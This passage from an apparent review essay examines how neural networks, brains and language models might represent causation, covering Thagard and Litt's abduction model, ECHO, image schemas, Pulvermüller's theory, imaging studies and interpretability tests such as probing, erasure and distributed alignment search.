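The simulated model stores the rule "tuberculosis leads to isoniazid" from cause to effect, and can still infer the cause from the effect because the two have different roles. If the designers had stored the rule backwards, with isoniazid as the cause, the bottle would have led to no hypothesis, because no rule would have had isoniazid as an effect.

The vector for "causes" contributes much less. All three rules contain it, so checking for it never excludes a rule. If the designers had replaced it everywhere with an unrelated vector called "precedes", the run would have been the same. They could have made the vector matter by adding a rule such as "g precedes b", which the model should reject as an explanation of b, but the vector would still be just a label to match. A doctor who knows that tuberculosis leads to isoniazid prescriptions also knows that throwing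 away the bottle won't cure the patient, and nothing in the simulation corresponds to this knowledge.

There were also no rival causes, because b was the effect in only one rule. Suppose the model also had "g causes b", where g is "a visitor left the bottle behind". Both rules would pass the checks. If the output population settled on an equal blend of the two causes, the blend would score about 0.71 against each, and the model would have no clear answer. If it settled on one, the choice would depend on noise or the order of learning. The rules don't record how common each cause is or what else it would explain, so the model has no good basis for choosing between them. It performs abduction in the weaker sense and doesn't meet Harman's condition for a warranted inference. Its satisfaction signal doesn't show that the inference is warranted, because a clear match produces the signal whether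 or not the hypothesis is good.

Even in the weaker sense, the model forms its hypothesis by looking up a relation it was given, that a causes b, rather than by inventing one. Much everyday diagnosis may work this way, but a scientist who proposes a new cause has no such relation to look up.

Thagard and Litt reply that they only meant to show that the process is feasible. Handling more rules and fillers would require larger populations of neurons and longer vectors, which they considered unnecessary for a simple demonstration of abduction in biologically plausible neurons. This is a fair answer to complaints about size. The network is also some evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's objection to connectionist networks, which Eliasmith set out to challenge, because its spiking neurons find the cause in a structured rule. Eliasmith attributes to them, and to the linguist Ray Jackendoff, the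 further conclusion that neural details are irrelevant to understanding thought. But a larger network still wouldn't have a way to compare rival causes, and "causes" would still be only a label.

The demonstration also falls short of another of their aims. *Models of Scientific Explanation* presents the model as showing how "multimodal distributed representations" can perform explanations, but nothing in the simulation connected its six fillers to sight, touch or smell. Using real sensory patterns instead might cause trouble, because the noise in a holographic code cancels reliably only when the elements of the vectors behave like random numbers, and neighbouring elements tend to be similar in a vector taken from an image. De Pasquale and Poirier (2016), in *Convolution and modal representations in Thagard and Stewart's neural theory of creativity*, say that there are reasons in principle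 to doubt that these operations work on sensory representations. They examine a later theory, which Thagard developed with Terrence Stewart, and propose to repair it with a second way of combining vectors and with semantic pointers, which are compressed vectors that a network can expand into fuller sensory patterns. They are optimistic about the repair because recent models suggest that the operations may work after all.

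### Weighing rival explanations

Thagard had already built ECHO, a network program that compares rival explanations. It applies his seven principles of explanatory coherence, which specify when statements support or undermine one another. ECHO uses a local code, with one unit for each hypothesis and one for each piece of evidence. If a hypothesis explains a piece of evidence, ECHO puts a positive link between their units. If two hypotheses contradict each other, it puts a negative link between them. Each piece of evidence also has a positive link to a special unit whose activation stays at 1, so that observations are believed to some degree on their own. An explanation that needs several hypotheses together gets weaker links, which favours simpler explanations.

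The network then updates all the units over and over until they stop changing. For each unit, it multiplies the activation of every linked unit by the weight of the link and adds up the products to get a net input. The new activation is

old × (1 − decay) + net × (1 − old), if the net input is positive  
old × (1 − decay) + net × (1 + old), if it is negative

This keeps every activation between −1 and 1. Positive values represent accepting a statement, and negative values represent rejecting it.

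Suppose a patient has a long-lasting cough and a shadow on the X-ray, and that tuberculosis or lung cancer could cause either finding. For simplicity, the example treats the two diagnoses as incompatible. Positive links have a weight of 0.04, negative links have a weight of −0.2, and the decay is 0.05. Every unit except the special one starts at 0.01. A bottle of isoniazid then adds a third piece of evidence, which only tuberculosis explains.

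| Evidence | Tuberculosis | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| cough and shadow | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| cough, shadow and isoniazid | 0.80 | −0.71 |

Without the bottle, the two diagnoses explain the same things and end up with equal activation. With it, tuberculosis gets more support, so its unit inhibits the lung cancer unit, which then inhibits it less in return. This turns a small advantage into a clear decision. The final activations aren't probabilities. They depend on the weights, and the −0.71 for lung cancer mostly reflects the strength of the negative link.

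ECHO's labels show which diagnosis it has accepted, and its links show which evidence supports that diagnosis, but neither shows which way the explanation runs. The links have the same weight in both directions, so ECHO would build the same link if someone told it that isoniazid explains tuberculosis instead of the reverse. A person specifies the direction in the typed instructions, and the network doesn't preserve it. The special unit treats observations differently from hypotheses, but causes can be observed too, so this difference doesn't reliably show the direction. Probabilistic networks, with which Thagard compares ECHO, do keep the direction, by using an arrow from each cause to its effects. However, they require the probability of each effect given its causes.

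ECHO also depends on a person to list the hypotheses it compares and say what each of them explains. Thagard and Litt's spiking model can retrieve a candidate cause, which is the part of abduction that ECHO leaves out, but it can't compare that candidate with others.

### Learning the rules

Some later models can infer rules from examples instead of being given them. Eliasmith describes a simple method for finding the vector that turns one set of patterns into another. For each example, the network correlates the starting pattern with the result, which gives a rough estimate of the transformation. It then averages these estimates, so the peculiarities of individual examples tend to cancel, leaving what the examples have in common.

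*A neural model of rule generation in inductive reasoning* (Rasmussen and Eliasmith, 2011) describes a spiking model that uses this idea to solve items from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a widely used intelligence test. Each item is a grid of figures that follows a hidden pattern, with the last figure missing. If each row shows one triangle, then two, then three, the model can estimate the vector for "one more" by comparing neighbouring figures. It then applies that vector to the last visible figure to get the missing one.

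In the 2020s, Michael Hersche, Giacomo Camposampiero and their colleagues also applied vector codes to puzzles of this type. They described the task as abduction, in which the solver looks for the rule that would explain the visible figures. Their systems compare several candidate rules with the complete rows, give more weight to those that fit better, and use the weighted rules to predict the missing figure. Rival hypotheses therefore compete within the vector code itself, which they couldn't do in Thagard and Litt's simulation. The designers wrote the rules by hand in the earlier versions, while later versions learned them from example puzzles.

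However, the regularities these rules describe don't have to be causal. The rule "Each figure has one more triangle than the figure before it" lets you predict the third figure from the second, but drawing an extra triangle on the second figure doesn't change the third, because the person who designed the puzzle caused both.

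## Can image schemas give a network the meaning of "cause"?

In Thagard and Litt's simulation, the vector for "causes" is only a label, so something else has to connect it with causation. Thagard thinks perception and movement make that connection. A baby sees one thing knock another away, and knocks things away herself, long before she learns the word "cause". On this view, she already has a neural pattern for such events, and the word later takes its meaning from that pattern.

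### One ball launches another

Thagard takes the pattern to be an image schema that the psychologist Jean Mandler calls CAUSED-MOTION, in which one object makes another move. *A narrative in three acts* (Besold, Hedblom and Kutz, 2017) gives containment as another example. An infant who has watched things go in and out of containers can predict that water will stay in a glass. Despite the name, an image schema can draw on sounds and the infant's own movements as well as sight.

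The linguist George Lakoff claims more broadly that people also use these schemas to understand things they can't see or touch. Besold and colleagues mention the idiom "to hit the wall", which describes a mental breakdown as if the person had been moving along a path and met an obstacle. If Lakoff is right, someone might understand "smoking causes cancer" as a kind of push, with smoking as the moving object and cancer as the object it sets in motion.

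Thagard's evidence comes partly from infants and partly from experiments by the psychologist Albert Michotte, who showed people simple moving shapes. Fugelsang, Roser and colleagues (2005) used a version with two white balls in *Brain mechanisms underlying perceptual causality*. The first ball rolls across the screen and stops when it touches the second, which immediately rolls away at about half the speed. In an earlier test of similar movies, viewers had the impression that the first ball caused the movement on 95.8% of trials. This fell to 4.2% when the second ball waited 170 milliseconds before moving, and to 10.4% when the first ball stopped 1.2 centimetres short. Fugelsang and colleagues also cite findings that people perceive causes this way very early in life and in different cultures.

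Nothing on the screen pushes anything, though. A computer draws both balls, and it could draw the second one rolling away without the first. If the viewer's schema represents causation, it misrepresents this movie. The impression depends on contact and timing, which are only a rough guide to what causes what. For example, a person who presses a switch causes a lamp across the room to light up without touching it.

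Thagard and Litt assumed that the brain has a neural version of CAUSED-MOTION, but they didn't put one in their simulation. Its vector for "causes" had no parts for objects, contact or movement.

### A schema as a pattern over units

Besold and colleagues show what the parts could be. They combine three simple schemas, for an object, for contact and for movement along a path, into a short story with three moments. At the first moment a circle is moving towards a square that is at rest. At the second they touch. The third moment can go in several ways:

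| Event | Circle at the third moment | Square at the third moment |
|---|---|---|
| blockage | rests against the square | at rest |
| bouncing | moves back | at rest |
| caused movement, first form | at rest | moves away |
| caused movement, second form | keeps moving | moves |

They wrote these descriptions for symbolic reasoning, but they are easy to turn into activations. Suppose a network has four units, each of which is 1 or 0. The first is 1 if the circle is moving at the first moment, the second if the square is moving at the first moment, the third if the two shapes touch at the second moment, and the fourth if the square is moving at the third moment. Both forms of caused movement give the pattern 1 0 1 1. An output unit that adds these activations with weights of 1, −1, 1 and 1 gets 3.

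Blockage and bouncing both give 1 0 1 0, which scores 2. A movie with a gap between the balls gives 1 0 0 1, which also scores 2. A movie in which the square was moving all along scores 2 as well. If the output unit switches on above 2.5, it responds only to caused movement. A designer chose these weights by hand, but a network could learn similar ones from examples. Besold and colleagues cite 1996 models by Terry Regier that learned to sort visual scenes into the categories that words mark.

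The pattern 1 0 1 1 has some advantages over an arbitrary vector for "causes". It overlaps with the pattern for blockage, so what a network learns about one event will partly carry over to the other. It also has a direction. If you play the first form of caused movement backwards, the square arrives, touches the circle and stops, and the circle leaves. This gives the pattern 0 1 1 0 and a score of 0, because this output unit detects only the circle moving the square. A second output unit, with the two objects swapped, would detect the square moving the circle.

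But the four units only record where things were and when, so they give the same pattern for a real collision and a computer animation of one. Someone who wanted to know whether the circle made the square move would need to tell the two apart.

### Would the second ball have moved anyway?

Besold and colleagues also describe the same events at a deeper level, using a simplified physics. In blockage, the circle's energy of motion turns into elastic energy, as when a ball is squashed against a wall. In bouncing, the circle keeps its energy and changes direction. In caused movement, it passes some or all of its energy to the square. This fits the philosophical view that causation is a process connecting cause and effect. However, they place image schemas as children experience them at the observable level, which includes movements and contacts but not energy. A child's schema would then leave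 out the energy transfer that distinguishes a push from a coincidence.

Pomarlan and Bateman's approach in *Embodied Functional Relations* is closer to defining causation by intervention. They argue that purely logical models of schemas "remain empty symbols", a problem shared by the label in Thagard and Litt's simulation. Their definition of support combines logic with a physics simulator. If a cup is on a table, the cup should stay at the same level relative to the table. If the table is disabled, so that it no longer acts on the cup, the cup should move down. A program can place the objects, run the simulation with the table enabled and then disabled, and measure how well the cup's path fits each expectation.

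They have robots in mind. A robot making popcorn drops the lid on its way to the pot, doesn't notice, and waits three minutes for the popcorn to cook. A routine for picking up dropped lids would fix this one mistake, but to understand what the lid is for, the robot needs to know what happens in a pot without one.

The same approach would work for the two balls, although Pomarlan and Bateman don't discuss them. A network could have one unit for whether the second ball moves when the first is present, and another for whether it moves when the first is removed. A real collision gives 1 0, while the animation gives 1 1 because the computer draws the second ball rolling away whether or not the first is there. Nothing in this code is specific to balls, contact or timing, so it could also describe smoking and cancer if probabilities replaced the ones and zeros.

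That generality is a reason to treat intervention as basic and contact as a clue to it. If people extend the CAUSED-MOTION schema to smoking, as Lakoff's claim suggests, they have to drop the contact and the timing, because a cancer can appear decades after the first cigarette. They have to keep the direction from cause to effect and the idea that there would have been less of the effect without the cause. Children may first learn this idea through the schema, though the idea isn't about motion.

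Nobody who watches one ball hit another also sees what would have happened without the collision. But a child can learn what difference her own actions make by trying them. If she hits a toy hanging over her cot, it moves, and if she lies still, it mostly doesn't.

### Learning causes by acting

The neuroscientist Friedemann Pulvermüller bases the concept of cause on such actions. *The case of CAUSE* (Pulvermüller, 2018) compares three circuits that could learn a causal link. The simplest connects two perceptions that often occur together. Someone whose brain had only this circuit would conclude that birds flying south cause the leaves to fall.

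The next circuit, based on the ideas of the psychologist Jean Piaget, connects a motor command, such as the one for hitting the toy, with the sight of the toy moving. The connection grows only if the two reliably occur together, so accidental results of a movement have little effect. Some evidence suggests that this kind of experience matters. Sticky mittens let babies who can't yet grasp things move objects around, and Pulvermüller reports that this affects how they learn the link between an action and its result.

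But people also learn causes by watching others. Pulvermüller therefore adds neurons that respond to the sight of the action and connects them to those for performing it. Watching someone else hit the toy now activates much of the same circuit. This model predicts that children learn more readily from human actions than from objects moving by themselves. Pulvermüller cites a study in which young children were more likely to infer a cause when a hand moved the first object than when the object moved on its own. The result fits his model, though children may just pay more attention to hands.

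He has more difficulty explaining causes that no person could bring about. His account implies that our understanding of lightning setting a tree alight still rests on our own bodily actions. He admits that this may not seem intuitive and that it needs more research.

### Kicking, switching and lowering the blinds

Even when he starts from actions, Pulvermüller doesn't think all causes share one pattern. Kicking a ball and blowing a horn use different parts of the body, and their effects are perceived through different senses. Many causal actions involve a short, strong force and a sudden change, but slowly turning a handle to lower the blinds involves neither. He describes causal actions as having a family resemblance, meaning that each resembles some of the others but no feature belongs to all of them.

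The word "cause" is hard to learn because it applies to so many different actions. Connections between neurons strengthen when the neurons fire together and weaken when they fire separately. If a child hears "cause" with a different action every time, each action is absent most times the word is heard, so the word should end up connected to none of them. Pulvermüller proposes that the word connects instead to features that several actions share. He calls the neurons for these features key neurons.

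A small example with invented numbers shows how this could work. A child hears the word once with each of four actions. Each time, the connection from each feature to the word grows by 1 if the action has that feature and shrinks by 0.5 if it doesn't. Any connection that ends up below zero disappears.

| Action | Sudden force | Object moves away | Brief sound | Foot | Turning hand | Total for "cause" |
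|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| kicking a ball | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| hitting a billiard ball with a cue | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| flipping a light switch | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| slowly lowering the blinds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first three features each occur twice and end with a connection of 1. The foot and the turning hand occur once each, end at −0.5 and drop out. The last column shows the sum of the remaining connections for each action. No feature occurs in all four actions, but the word is still connected to a pattern of three features, and it will respond to new actions that have some of them.

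The example also shows the limits of this kind of learning. Lowering the blinds gets no support, although the child heard the word with it as often as with the others. Smoking causes cancer without any sudden force, movement or sound, so it would get no support either. And a clap of thunder just as a cup falls off a shelf would get some support whether or not the thunder shook the shelf. Pulvermüller's answer to the first two cases would be that once some words have a basis in experience, people can learn others from explanations, as someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" can learn "zebra". For cases like the thunder, the account has to rely on the link to the child's own actions, which is supposed to stop her from treating every coincidence as a cause.

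In this model, the word helps hold the concept together. Before a child learns the word, or another symbol that does the same job, she may have many patterns for causal events but none for causation. Pulvermüller suggests that the key neurons could be in the areas for movement and perception, where they would stand for shared features, or in neighbouring areas, where they happen to receive signals from several different actions. He prefers the first possibility because it can accommodate more of the findings, but says the data aren't enough to choose between them.

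### Looking for "cause" in the brain

If the brain has one pattern for causation, the same area might become active whenever people perceive or infer a cause. Fugelsang and colleagues looked for this activity while 16 people watched the movies of the two balls. The participants only had to press a button to show whether the balls were moving left or right, and nobody asked them about causes.

The launching movies produced more activity than the movies with a gap or a delay, mainly in one area of the right frontal lobe and one area of the right parietal lobe. The frontal area was more active than it was during either control movie. The parietal area was more active than it was during the delay movies, and an area in the right temporal lobe was more active than it was during the gap movies. Fugelsang and colleagues conclude that seeing a cause involves a network of areas, some of them general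 ones for attention and control. They ignored very small clusters but didn't correct their threshold for the number of places they tested, so some of the smaller results may be due to chance.

Two earlier studies had found different areas, on both sides of the brain, including one that responds to visual motion. Those studies compared a movie of a collision with a control movie in which one ball passed under a stationary ball, so the extra activity during the collision may have been a response to the extra movement. To avoid this problem, Fugelsang and colleagues had two balls moving in all of their movies.

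Seeing one ball launch another is also very different from working out why someone is ill. In *Dissociating Processes Supporting Causal Perception and Causal Inference in the Brain*, Roser, Fugelsang and colleagues tested two patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. Only with their right hemispheres could the patients distinguish movies of one ball launching another from movies with a gap or delay. The researchers argue that perceiving a cause and inferring one are separate processes. If so, launching may not be a good model for causal thought in general.

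To study inference, the neuroscientists Miriam Hauptman and Marina Bedny had 20 people read pairs of sentences in a brain scanner for *Animacy semantic network supports causal inferences about illness*. In some pairs, the first sentence suggested a cause for an illness, such as sitting near sneezing passengers before getting COVID. In others, it suggested a cause for mechanical damage, such as dropping a phone before finding it shattered. For the control pairs, the researchers shuffled the same sentences, so that someone dropped her things and then had COVID. Participants looked for occasional magical events, such as a person growing a cucumber nose, so they had to pay attention to the meaning but didn't have to judge causes.

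The pairs about illness produced more activity than the other pairs in part of the precuneus, an area near the back of the brain that also responds to thoughts about people and animals. The pairs about mechanical damage did the same in an area that responds to thoughts about places. No area responded more to both kinds of causal pair than to the shuffled ones. The networks for language and logic tended to be more active for the shuffled pairs, probably because unrelated sentences are harder to connect.

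Averaging activity across a brain region can hide information in the pattern of activity, so Hauptman and Bedny also trained classifiers on small patches of the brain to tell causal pairs from shuffled ones. The classifiers didn't succeed in every comparison for any patch. This is fairly good evidence against a single brain region for causation, or at least against one that becomes active when people read about familiar causes. But each scanner measurement averages over a very large number of neurons and could miss finer patterns. Hauptman and Bedny also point out that their sentences gave the cause first and relied on things people already know. They think more general systems may take part when a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease or when someone discovers a new cause. Other researchers have proposed a "causal engine" in the frontal lobe that handles causes of every kind.

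People apply some of the same principles to all sorts of causes, so their brains must have something in common across these cases. The common element could be a way of using knowledge that different brain areas apply to their own subjects, without any pattern of activity that means "cause". Artificial networks may organize causal knowledge differently from brains, but the possibility matters for interpreting them. A researcher who uses sentences about collisions to find a direction for "cause" may have found only a direction for collisions. To find out, the researcher would have to test it on sentences about other kinds of causes, such as illness.

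### Above, below and behind in a language model

A model trained only on text has never hit a toy or watched a ball. Pulvermüller thinks this rules out understanding. Suppose someone tells you that "perro", "gato" and "tarasca" are closely related words, and that a gato will occasionally "ronronea". You have learned something about how these words go together, but not what any of them is about. He concludes that vectors based on which words occur together can't explain meaning by themselves.

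Some researchers respond by supplying the schemas. *Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (Olivier and Bouraoui, 2025) and *Grounding Agent Reasoning in Image Schemas* (2025) both propose neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with explicit symbols. Adding schemas to a system doesn't show whether a language model that learned from text has any.

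Some evidence concerns the simpler spatial relations from which people might build a schema. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave a small model from the Llama 3.2 family sentences such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six relations. They trained probes on the model's activations to identify the relation. The probes did so almost perfectly, as you would expect when the sentence states the relation.

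Tehenan and colleagues then tested whether the directions for these relations fit together as the relations do in space. "Above" should point the opposite way from "below", and adding "above" to "right" should give the direction for "diagonally above and to the right". In the model's full activation space, the directions fit this pattern only weakly. In the last layer they tested, "left" and "right" came within 15 degrees of being opposites, but "above" and "below" were 63 degrees off and "in front" and "behind" were 84 degrees off. The sums missed the diagonal directions by an average of 67 degrees.

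The fit became much better when the activations were reduced to a few dimensions with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which data vary most. All three pairs were then within about 12 degrees of being opposites, and the sums were off by an average of 6 degrees in the test with two spatial dimensions. With three dimensions, the errors ranged from 4 to 34 degrees. The model therefore seems to have a small spatial component, mixed with much other information about the same words.

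To see whether the model uses this component, Tehenan and colleagues added one of the directions to its activations and asked it where the object was. The model's answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 cases. The success rate was 100% for "above", "below" and "left", 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and 5% for "behind". They suggest that "in front of" is difficult because it consists of several tokens, but this doesn't explain why "behind", a single word, did much worse.

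The successes also have two possible explanations. Adding the direction for "above" may have changed where the model represents the cup, or it may just have made the model more likely to produce the word "above". Asking a question with an answer other than "above" would help distinguish these explanations. If the model now represents the cup as above the table, it should say that the table is below the cup, and that something dripping from the cup could land on the table.

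Tehenan and colleagues studied only objects at rest, and they say that movement and change over time remain to be investigated. CAUSED-MOTION involves both, because the positions of two balls don't show whether they are about to collide or are lying still.

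## How can we tell that a network uses a relation we decode?

Tehenan and colleagues changed a model's answers by adding a direction for "above" to its activations, but this may have worked only by making the word "above" more likely. Adding a direction for "causes" could likewise change answers only by making the word "causes" more likely.

A tiny imaginary network makes it easier to compare tests for whether a network uses a relation we decode. It reads a sentence about two events, A and B, and then answers the question "Does A cause B?" It answers yes if the sum of two of its units' activations is positive, and no if the sum is negative.

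| Sentence | First event named | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | A | 2 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| B is caused by A | B | 0 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| B causes A | B | −2 | 0 | −2 | no |
| A is caused by B | A | 0 | −2 | −2 | no |

The sum of the two units depends only on which event is the cause. The difference (unit 1 minus unit 2) depends only on which event comes first in the sentence. It is 2 when A comes first and −2 when B does. Neither unit alone determines the answer, since each is 0 for one "yes" sentence and one "no" sentence. An outside researcher sees the activations and the answers, but doesn't know any of this in advance.

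### Reading the relation with a probe

Suppose the researcher trains a probe only on "A causes B" and "B causes A". The difference is 2 for the first and −2 for the second, so a probe that reads the difference gets both right. But it has learned word order, so it gets both passive sentences wrong, while a probe that reads the sum gets all four sentences right. Both probes get the active sentences right, so a researcher who tests only those has no reason to prefer either probe. A matched-wording control therefore uses some pairs of sentences that differ in the relation but not the word order, and others that differ in the word order but not the relation.

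A probe can also identify the cause from the events alone. Smoking is a cause in most sentences that mention it, so a probe might only be recognising smoking. To prevent this, each event has to appear in both roles, as in "smoking causes stress" and "stress causes smoking".

A probe can also memorise its examples. If the activations for 4,000 sentences are linearly independent, a linear probe with 4,096 inputs can fit any labels for them, even random ones. Testing on new sentences helps less if they contain the same words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual check, called a control task. The researcher gives each word a random label, keeps that label wherever the word appears, and trains a second probe to predict it. The second probe can do well only by memorising words. For the imagined network, the researcher could give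 each pair of events a random "yes" or "no" in the same way. To pass the check, the real probe has to score clearly higher than the one trained on random labels.

On some tasks, a probe can work out the rules behind its labels for itself, so its accuracy doesn't show that the model learned them. *Latent Causal Probing* (Jin and Rinard, 2024) proposes a stricter comparison for such tasks. Its language model learned from short programs that move a robot around a grid, with text that showed only the first and last states of the grid. One probe is trained to recover the states in between. A second probe, on the same activations, is trained to recover the states that the programs would have produced if the commands had different meanings. A probe could work out the rules for either set of states, but the model had a reason to learn only the first set. If the first probe does better, some of its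 accuracy must come from what the model learned, provided the alternative states are at least as easy for a probe to learn.

None of these controls shows that the network uses what the probe decodes. In the imagined network, a probe for which event comes first would pass them all because the difference records the order of events, but the network's answer to "Does A cause B?" doesn't depend on that difference.

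In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe along one direction in Chameleon-7B, a model that handles images and text, could distinguish spatial problems from logical ones in early layers, from 0 to 15. Intervening along the same direction had its largest effect at layer 5, but that layer did not stand out in the probe's accuracy.

### Erasing the direction

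The next test erases what the probe found. To erase the sum in the imagined network, the researcher subtracts the average of the two units from each of them. The state for "A causes B" changes from (2, 0) to (1, −1), which sums to 0. All four sentences now give a sum of 0, so the network can't answer. To erase the difference, the researcher sets both units to their average. The state becomes (1, 1), which still sums to 2, and all four answers stay the same. A probe can read the sum and the difference equally well, but erasing each one shows that the network needs only the sum to answer.

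Elazar and colleagues used this method on language models. They found a direction with a linear probe, removed it and measured the change in performance. Removing any direction may do some damage, so the researcher should also remove random directions for comparison.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned features. It ranks these features once by how closely they match the probe and once by how sensitive the model's output is to them. Removing the features that ranked high on both measures flipped the model's output substantially more than removing an equal number that ranked high only on their match to the probe, or an equal number chosen at random. A successful probe may therefore rely partly on features that the model hardly uses.

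Erasing a direction can mislead us in two ways. If the network has a second copy of the relation, or later layers make up for the loss, the answers may not change even though the network normally uses the direction. And if the answers do get worse, we still can't tell from that what the direction meant. The sum could mean "A is the cause" or just "the answer is yes", and erasing it would have the same effect in both cases.

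### Swapping one fact between two sentences

A swap tests the meaning more directly. The researcher runs the network on a base sentence and a source sentence, then copies part of the source's activations into the base. Suppose the base is "A causes B", for which the two units have a sum of 2 and a difference of 2, and the source is "B causes A", for which both values are −2. Copying only the sum gives the base a sum of −2 and a difference of 2, so the units become 0 and −2, which is the network's state for "A is caused by B". The network's answer changes to no, while A is still the first event named.

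The researcher can also vary the question to find out whether the copied part means "A is the cause" or "the answer is yes". Suppose a larger version of the network can take either question as input. The base is now "A causes B" with the question "Does B cause A?", and the source is "B causes A" with the question "Does A cause B?" The correct answer to both is no. If the copied part holds the answer, the network will still output no after the swap. If it holds the relation, the network should output yes, because B is now the cause.

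*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) sets a similar standard for models that control robots. If a direction represents the height of a red mug, raising the value along it should make the model produce movements suited to a higher mug.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues apply a theory called causal abstraction, which turns this kind of test into a general standard. The researcher writes a small structural causal model of how the network might reach its answers. For the imagined network, the model has one variable for which event is the cause and another for which comes first, and each determines the answer to one question. The researcher then replaces a variable's value with the value it takes on another input, and makes the matching swap inside the network. The network counts as implementing the model if the two always give the same output after such swaps.

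Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps for which the two outputs agree. The four sentences give 16 pairs of base and source, including each sentence paired with itself. Suppose the network also answers "Which event comes first?" from the difference. The researcher is trying to change only the cause, and a result of exactly 0 counts as a failure.

| Part copied from the source | "Does A cause B?" | "Which event comes first?" |
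|---|---|---|
| unit 1 | 8 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| both units | 16 of 16 | 8 of 16 |
| the sum | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |

Copying both units gives a perfect score on the causal question, but only because it replaces everything the network has recorded about the sentence, as the second question shows. Copying one unit fails on both questions because the relation is spread over the two units.

In a real network, nobody knows in advance which combination of units to copy. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues devised, learns it. The method rotates the activation space, copies some of the new coordinates from source to base, and rotates back:

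*h*\* = *R*⁻¹[(1 − *m*) ∘ *Rh*(base) + *m* ∘ *Rh*(source)]

Here *R* is the rotation, *m* is 1 for the coordinates to copy and 0 for the rest, and ∘ multiplies matching elements. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation and adjusts it, keeping the network's weights fixed, until the network's outputs after a swap match the causal model's as often as possible. For the imagined network, a rotation of 45 degrees puts the sum on one axis and the difference on the other.

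Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the search so that it also learns how many coordinates to copy. They applied it to Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters, which was 85% accurate when asked whether a price lay between two limits. The hypothesis that Alpaca checks whether the price is above the lower limit reached an interchange accuracy of 0.90, and the hypothesis that it checks both limits separately reached 0.86. Two other methods that would also solve the task scored lower, with 0.70 for computing the midpoint between the limits and 0.72 for treating the two limits as a single item.

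A score of 0.70 for those last two hypotheses is only about 0.10 higher than random rotations score, because many swaps don't change the correct answer. Random rotations score about 0.60 for these hypotheses and about 0.50 for the first two. Interchange accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without such a baseline.

### When the map does the work

Distributed alignment search assumes that a rotation can line up a variable with a few coordinates, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that almost any network can be matched perfectly to any algorithm for the task it solves, if the map between them can be as complicated as you like.

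For example, a network might have merely memorised the answers to the four sentences, with an unrelated state for each. A complicated map could label each state with the cause and the first event named. After a swap, it could convert the new labels into a state that produces the required answer. The network would pass the test even though the map, rather than the network, had computed which event was the cause.

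The proof requires that the possible inputs be countable, as texts are, and that every layer keep different inputs distinct. It must also be possible to produce every output from every layer, the order of the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers, and the network must solve the task.

Sutter and colleagues found good matches in experiments even without the last condition. In their task, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". A flexible map achieved perfect interchange accuracy on untrained Pythia language models of every size they tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The largest model began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex maps fitted it almost perfectly at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained.

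One reply is to allow only simple maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do have non-linear representations. This is only weak evidence that little is lost by using linear maps, because most researchers have searched only with linear maps.

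Another reply is to require that the match hold in new conditions. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as "extreme overfitting" and offer no guarantee that anyone could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. Wu and colleagues had already tried such checks on Alpaca with linear maps. When they learned a rotation from questions with one pair of price limits and tested it with another pair, the accuracy went from 0.94 to 0.95. It was 0.83 both when they put irrelevant text before the question and when the model had to say "True" or "False" instead of "yes" or "no". In an untrained model with the same design, the best match reached 69%, barely above the 66% from always giving the most common answer, and it fell to 0% on all of these checks.

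Linear maps can still produce false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that join a direction the network doesn't use to an unrelated one that controls its output. Suppose a network has one unit for the gender of a sentence's subject (−2 for "man", 2 for "woman") and another for grammatical number (−1 for singular). The network makes the verb plural if the number unit is above 0, and gender has no effect on the verb.

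The state for "man" is (−2, −1), with a sum of −3 and a difference of −1, and the state for "woman" is (2, −1), with a sum of 1. If a researcher copies the sum from "woman" into "man" and keeps the difference, the units become 0 and 1, and the verb turns plural. The same swap correctly identified the relation in the first network, but here it could lead someone who saw only this result to conclude that the network makes verbs plural for women.

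The paper reports such a match in pythia-1b, a language model that has no such rule, using a rotation followed by a linear change to just two coordinates. It also reports a match for a more plausible variable, the carried 1 that Llama 3.1 8B might represent separately when it adds 27 and 64. If it does, replacing that carry with "no carry" from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. The slightly more flexible map could produce such changes, but when the researchers erased the two dimensions it had found, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before and about 99.1% after erasing random pairs of dimensions. Backup copies could hide some of the loss, but the model evidently depended little on those two dimensions.

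The positions of the ordinary activations also helped distinguish genuine cases from false ones. In a genuine case, where the number of the subject determined the number of the verb, the states for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs. In the false cases, the inputs differed along one direction and the output changed along a perpendicular one. Makelov and colleagues had described a special case of this illusion in 2024, in which the first direction has no effect on the output. Critics replied that a genuine representation may lie partly along such a direction, so finding one doesn't prove an illusion.

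### How far apart reading and use can be

Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared decoding and use during training. The study covers six Pythia models, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight stages of training and on four kinds of short-answer task. For each combination, Xun trained a probe to predict a target variable from the residual stream. Xun then added the probe's direction to the activations and measured how much more this raised the correct answer's score, relative to its rivals, than adding random directions of the same length did.

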